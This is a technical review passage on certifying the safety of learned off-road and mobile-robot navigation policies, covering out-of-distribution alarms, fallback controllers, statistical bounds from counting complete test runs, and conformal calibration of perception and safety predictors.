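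More recent trials show both missed obstacles and false ones. In *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), a learned system called WayFASTER treated a log as passable and failed to detect rocks covered with leaves. A system that used only the shape of the terrain treated grass and bushes as obstacles and found no way through. The leaf-covered rocks are difficult for any novelty check to flag, because leaves are familiar.

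A safety filter can help without detecting that anything is unfamiliar. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) tested a walking robot with obstacles unlike those in its training. In ten trials with each type, the learned policy alone hit ladders that had protruding tubes twice and hanging tubes four times. With a filter based on a control barrier function, it hit neither, but twenty trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

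### What to do after an alarm

Once a rover has detected unfamiliar ground, it can slow down, stop, switch to another controller or call a person.

Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time. But *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) points out that a moderate speed can be dangerous on terrain that a vehicle could cross safely by going either slower or faster. For example, a vehicle that brakes halfway across a ditch might end up in it.

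*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) surveys several ways to switch controllers. One method computes the states a system run by a reinforcement-learning controller could reach in the near future, and hands over to a safety controller if any of them is dangerous. Another, called FORTRESS, uses large pre-trained models to generate new fallback plans and accepts a plan if it is not close to a known failure. That test is weakest for hazards nobody has recorded. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) suggests switching to a more conservative filter whenever the robot's estimates become unreliable.

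Many field tests still rely on a human operator as the fallback. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) describes trials with an all-terrain vehicle on five courses totalling over 1,500 m. An operator took over whenever the vehicle was about to enter lethal terrain or had committed to a route that didn't lead to the goal. This operator was watching the vehicle and could see the danger directly, whereas a remote operator who waits for a rover to call depends on the rover to detect the danger. If the operator needs ten seconds to respond and the rover is travelling at 2 m/s, it covers 20 m before the operator acts, so it has to stop before asking for help.

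### When a fallback makes a run safe

A fallback prevents a violation only if the rover detects the problem from farther away than the distance it travels while reacting and braking. On ice, the vehicle in the earlier example needed about 12.7 m to stop from 5 m/s, and half a second of processing would add 2.5 m. At 2 m/s, the total is only about 3 m, so an alarm at 8 m leaves about 5 m to spare.

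The rate of missed alarms also needs a limit. Let h be the probability that a run includes a situation in which the policy would enter a hazard, m the probability that no timely alarm follows, and f the probability that the fallback fails after a timely alarm. Leaving aside any harm from false alarms,

P(violation) ≤ h(m + f).

With h = 20%, m = 5% and f = 2%, the limit is 1.4%. Engineers can estimate m for fog or snow if they have recorded those conditions, but the estimate may not hold for a condition they have never seen.

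Lowering the alarm threshold reduces m but causes more false alarms. If 1% of ordinary images trigger an alarm, independently of one another, a run of 1,000 images will almost certainly include at least one false alarm. A rover that ends its run at the first alarm would rarely finish, and an operator who receives ten false alarms per run may stop checking them carefully.

Finally, the system must be able to reach a safe state when the alarm sounds. The simulated highway car could not drive below 20 m/s, so it could not stop. A rover can stop almost anywhere on firm, level ground, but on thin ice or a tidal flat it may be in more danger if it stays where it is. The planner therefore has to keep a way out available at every step. The ground the rover has just crossed is often the best choice because it has already carried the rover's weight, regardless of what the camera reported.

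## Testing the whole policy instead of its perception

Engineers can also skip perception coverage and test the finished rover. They freeze everything that affects its behaviour, including the perception model, the policy and any shield or fallback. Then they send it on complete runs and count how many include a violation.

### Counting complete runs

If the true violation rate is 1%, the chance that 299 independent runs all pass without a violation is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. At any higher rate, the chance is smaller still. Engineers who see 299 clean runs can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For a general limit p, the number of clean runs n must satisfy

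(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

A limit of 5% requires 59 runs and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. If the engineers decide in advance to tolerate one violation, the 1% limit takes 473 runs instead of 299.

Policies that meet the limit often fail this test. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the limit, completes 299 runs without a violation only 22% of the time. To pass with 90% probability, a policy would need a true violation rate of about 0.035%.

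After a failed test, engineers will want to retrain the policy and try again, but repeated attempts weaken the evidence from an eventual pass. If they test 20 versions that all have a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. By the union bound, requiring 597 clean runs per attempt maintains 95% confidence over 20 attempts.

### A certificate for a safety filter

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use complete runs to certify a vehicle that switches between two controllers. The nominal controller drives towards the goal but may be unsafe. The other, the safe policy, is trained with reinforcement learning only to avoid failure. Training also produces a value function V(x), which estimates the smallest safety margin the safe policy would leave during a run that starts in state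 x. A positive value means that the policy should avoid failure, but the estimate can be too high.

The first phase calibrates the switch. The researchers take one random state from each of 10,000 simulated runs and let the safe policy drive on from there. The nonconformity score is the amount by which V overestimated the room, or zero if it didn't. Conformal prediction turns these scores into a margin q̂. On the road, the filter predicts the next state under the nominal controller. If V for that state exceeds q̂, the nominal controller acts; otherwise the safe policy takes over.

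Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that policy-induced shift can affect this phase. They collect the calibration states with a switch that has no margin. Adding the margin changes when the vehicle switches and therefore which states it reaches.

The second phase avoids the problem by testing the finished combination. The researchers start it from N new, independent states and count the k runs that include a violation. Their theorem gives the probability of a safe run as

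P(safe run) ~ Beta(N − k, k + 1).

For N = 299 and k = 0, the 5% quantile of this distribution is 0.05^(1/299), or about 0.990, which matches the 299-run rule. The proof treats the count as split conformal prediction with α = (k + 1)/(N + 1). That step is doubtful because conformal prediction requires α to be fixed before the data are seen, and k depends on the data. The lower limits are still sound because they are the standard exact confidence limits for a proportion.

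In the simulated test, a vehicle had to overtake another one without hitting an oncoming vehicle or leaving the road. The nominal controller alone caused a violation in 46% of 50 trials. Five separately trained filters cut this to between 2% and 22%, and two ways of combining all five gave 4% and 6%. A rate of 4% is only two violations in 50 trials, so the formula above supports only an upper bound of about 12% on the true rate.

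The filter with the largest margin had the most violations, and the one with the smallest had the fewest. Tabbara and colleagues blame excessive caution, because a large margin activates the safe policy far from danger, in situations that policy rarely encountered in training. But a large margin also indicates an inaccurate value function, so the comparison can't separate the effect of caution from the effect of inaccuracy.

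The vehicle in this study knows its exact state and has no camera. The second phase would work the same way with a camera, because it counts only what happens to the vehicle.

### Predicting the chance of safety from images

Counting runs gives an average over all situations, but a warning system needs an estimate for the current one. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained networks to use the last few camera images to estimate the probability that a vehicle will be safe a chosen number of frames later. They tested the networks on a simulated racing car that had to stay on its track, a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a physical model car that had to stay in its lane. Image-based reinforcement-learning policies controlled the two simulated systems.

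Here, a prediction is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so about 80% of the cases with a prediction of 80% should turn out safe. To bound the remaining error, the researchers sort recorded cases into bins with similar predictions. From each bin they draw M random samples of N cases and compare the average prediction in each sample with the share of cases that were safe. They use the ⌈(M+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest gap as the bin's error bound c and replace each prediction g in the bin with the interval from g − c to g + c.

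With a 95% target, the bounds held in 96.2% of cases for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart and 98.5% for the model car. The average bound was about 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the cart and 6 for the model car.

This guarantee applies only to the average of a bin, so a bin with an 80% prediction could mix situations that are almost certainly safe with others that are almost certainly unsafe. All the samples also come from the same recorded cases, so drawing more of them can't correct for an unrepresentative recording. Finally, the prediction covers only one future frame, so it doesn't rule out a car leaving the track and returning before then.

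Predicting a plain "safe" or "unsafe" label was harder. On the racing car, the network with the best overall accuracy labeled 18% of unsafe cases safe when predicting 60 frames ahead, and 36% when predicting 180 frames ahead.

Some of the networks forecast future images, which can be badly distorted, and then judge whether those images are safe. On 500 images that included such distortions, the racing task's safety classifier labeled 53% of unsafe cases safe, compared with 0.4% on normal images. Adapting the classifier to each image without labels reduced this to 7%. The test doesn't cover new terrain or lighting. Mao and colleagues expect the intervals to widen on unfamiliar runs, but calibration fixes c for each bin in advance, so a confident mistake can still have a narrow interval.

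*SAFECAST* (2026) addresses deployment shift more directly. It predicts whether a run will fail by using the internal signals of a frozen policy that acts on images and language, and it changes the data used to train and calibrate the predictor.

### How the two routes compare

Certification by runs needs one label per run, recording whether a violation occurred, while calibrating perception needs the true state of the ground in every image. Both can use the same number of runs. If engineers take the largest perception error in each of 59 calibration runs and use the highest of these as the threshold, they have 95% confidence that errors will stay within it in at least 95% of new runs. A careful driver or a drone can collect the calibration images, whereas certification exposes the rover to the accidents it is meant to rule out.

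A certificate based on runs of the whole policy no longer holds after retraining, so engineers have to repeat the runs. A perception certificate can be used with several planners if the calibration covers every viewpoint, as it does for the rooms in Dixit and colleagues' work. But each planner still needs a controller that is safe whenever the perception is right, and COPPOL's reward does not provide one.

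Predictors of safety may also work for more than one policy. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024) compared predictors trained for a single controller with predictors that could learn from several in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, the earlier version of their work. They found no significant difference in accuracy among networks that judge safety without forecasting images. A newly trained policy could still take the camera to views that are missing from the earlier controllers' data.

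A count of violations doesn't show what caused them. Suppose a rover has four violations in 299 runs. The camera may have missed four pits, or the wheels may have slipped four times beside pits that the camera found. Engineers need the recorded perception output and a true map to tell which happened. A perception test would detect the missed pits but not the slipping wheels.

Environment shift undermines both certificates. Test runs support a claim only about the mix of sites, weather and starting points from which the engineers drew them. Under a different mix, the violation rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of runs. Even without a shift, 300 runs at ten sites contain only ten independent draws of a site. If 5% of all sites have deep mud that looks firm, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten does. To support a claim about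 new sites, the engineers have to use a different site for each run.

Complete runs at the new site have the advantage of exposing failures nobody thought to look for, such as those caused by ice even when the detector works perfectly. Doing the runs in simulation makes them harmless, but the certificate then covers only the simulator.

### An experiment on the disputed inference

It is disputed whether a perception model that met its coverage target at one site will keep a policy safe on new terrain or in new light. To test this, researchers would freeze the perception model, its threshold and the policy, then change the terrain or lighting. COPPOL's noise test left the satellite image unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the policy would stay safe under those changes.

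The experiment needs four conditions: the familiar site, new terrain in familiar light, familiar terrain in new light, and new terrain in new light. The last condition is necessary because the effects of terrain and light may not be additive. For example, a low sun has little effect on a flat plain but casts long shadows among boulders.

In each condition, the researchers would record three results.

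| Measurement | Method | What a worse result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on random views | Place the camera at random positions, without the policy | The environment has made perception less reliable |
| Coverage on visited views | Use the images recorded while the policy drives | If only this falls, the policy is going where perception is weak |
| True violations | Compare each run with a hazard map that doesn't depend on the camera | If coverage holds, the problem is probably in the control, such as wheels slipping |

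The experiment also has to test whether any benefit comes from calibration or just from marking a larger area. Lowering the plain network's cutoff until it marks the same area wouldn't test this, because it would only reproduce COPPOL's mask. Researchers could instead keep the usual cutoff and widen every marked region by the same number of pixels until the mask covers as much area at the familiar site as the calibrated mask does. They would then train a policy on each mask with the same reward and freeze both policies. If the widened mask prevented as many violations, the larger marked area would explain the benefit, and engineers could get it without calibration.

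An 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 1% and 5%, using a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, requires about 285 runs per mask in each condition. A 90% chance requires about 381. With 285 runs, the researchers would expect about 3 violations at the lower rate and 14 at the higher one. Testing the plain, widened and calibrated masks in all four conditions would therefore require 3,420 runs, each on different ground. Reinforcement learning can also produce quite different policies from the same setup, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with several trained policies. An experiment of this size is realistic mainly in simulation.

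### Published experiments that come close

A non-exhaustive search of recent preprints found no experiment that meets all these conditions. The closest match was *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025). A simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal while keeping set distances from trees, vehicles and a person, such as 4 m from the person and 0.5 m from a tree. It built a map from camera and depth images, and conformal prediction gave each map cell a set of possible labels. For each cell, the planner used the label in its set that required the greatest distance.

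As Dixit and colleagues did with rooms, Sundarsingh and colleagues gave each of 50 calibration environments a single worst-case score, but they checked only ten paths in each environment. They tested the robot in 61 new environments. They then kept the same calibration and tested it in environments that had a different number and arrangement of trees and were lit as at dusk or dawn. In the table, "map correct" is the share of environments in which every label set contained the true label throughout the run. A mission succeeds if the robot reaches the goal and keeps every required distance.

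| Label sets | Target | Map correct | Mission success | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label only | – | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Calibrated sets, new trees and light | 90% | 80.3% | 93.4% | – |

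The shift lowered the share of correct maps by about ten percentage points, while failed missions rose only from two to four. With 61 environments, chance could explain either change. The researchers changed the trees and the light together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The robot also planned with a standard search algorithm called A*, not a learned policy, so the test doesn't show how a policy trained to seek reward would behave on a faulty map.

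The study has no baseline with an equal margin, but two rows of the table allow a rough comparison. The uncalibrated sets with a 95% target and the calibrated sets with an 85% target led to paths of the same average length and similar mission success, at 93.3% and 95.1%, even though the calibrated maps were correct far more often. Path length is a crude measure of caution, but the comparison suggests that caution accounts for much of the improvement in mission success.

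In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) froze a policy trained by reinforcement learning and changed the colours, the lighting or both in its camera's view, running 200 episodes for each variant. On an indoor navigation task, the average safety cost per episode was 6.9 under normal conditions, 7.8 with new colours, 5.7 with new lighting and 10.7 with both. Neither change did much harm alone, but the two together did, which supports testing them together as well as separately. On a second navigation task, however, the safety cost fell in all three variants. The experiment involved no coverage guarantee, and the layout of obstacles stayed the same.

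Two other studies contain parts of the design. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) checks coverage in an environment not used for calibration, on a regular grid of positions, speeds and commands, so no policy influences which cases are counted. But it checks coverage of errors in predicted motion, and it excludes every case that involves a collision. *SAFTER* (2026) tests a learned policy with a safety filter on increasingly unfamiliar obstacle layouts, including 30 physical trials per map. Its robot senses obstacles with a laser scanner instead of a camera. Even 30 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 10%.
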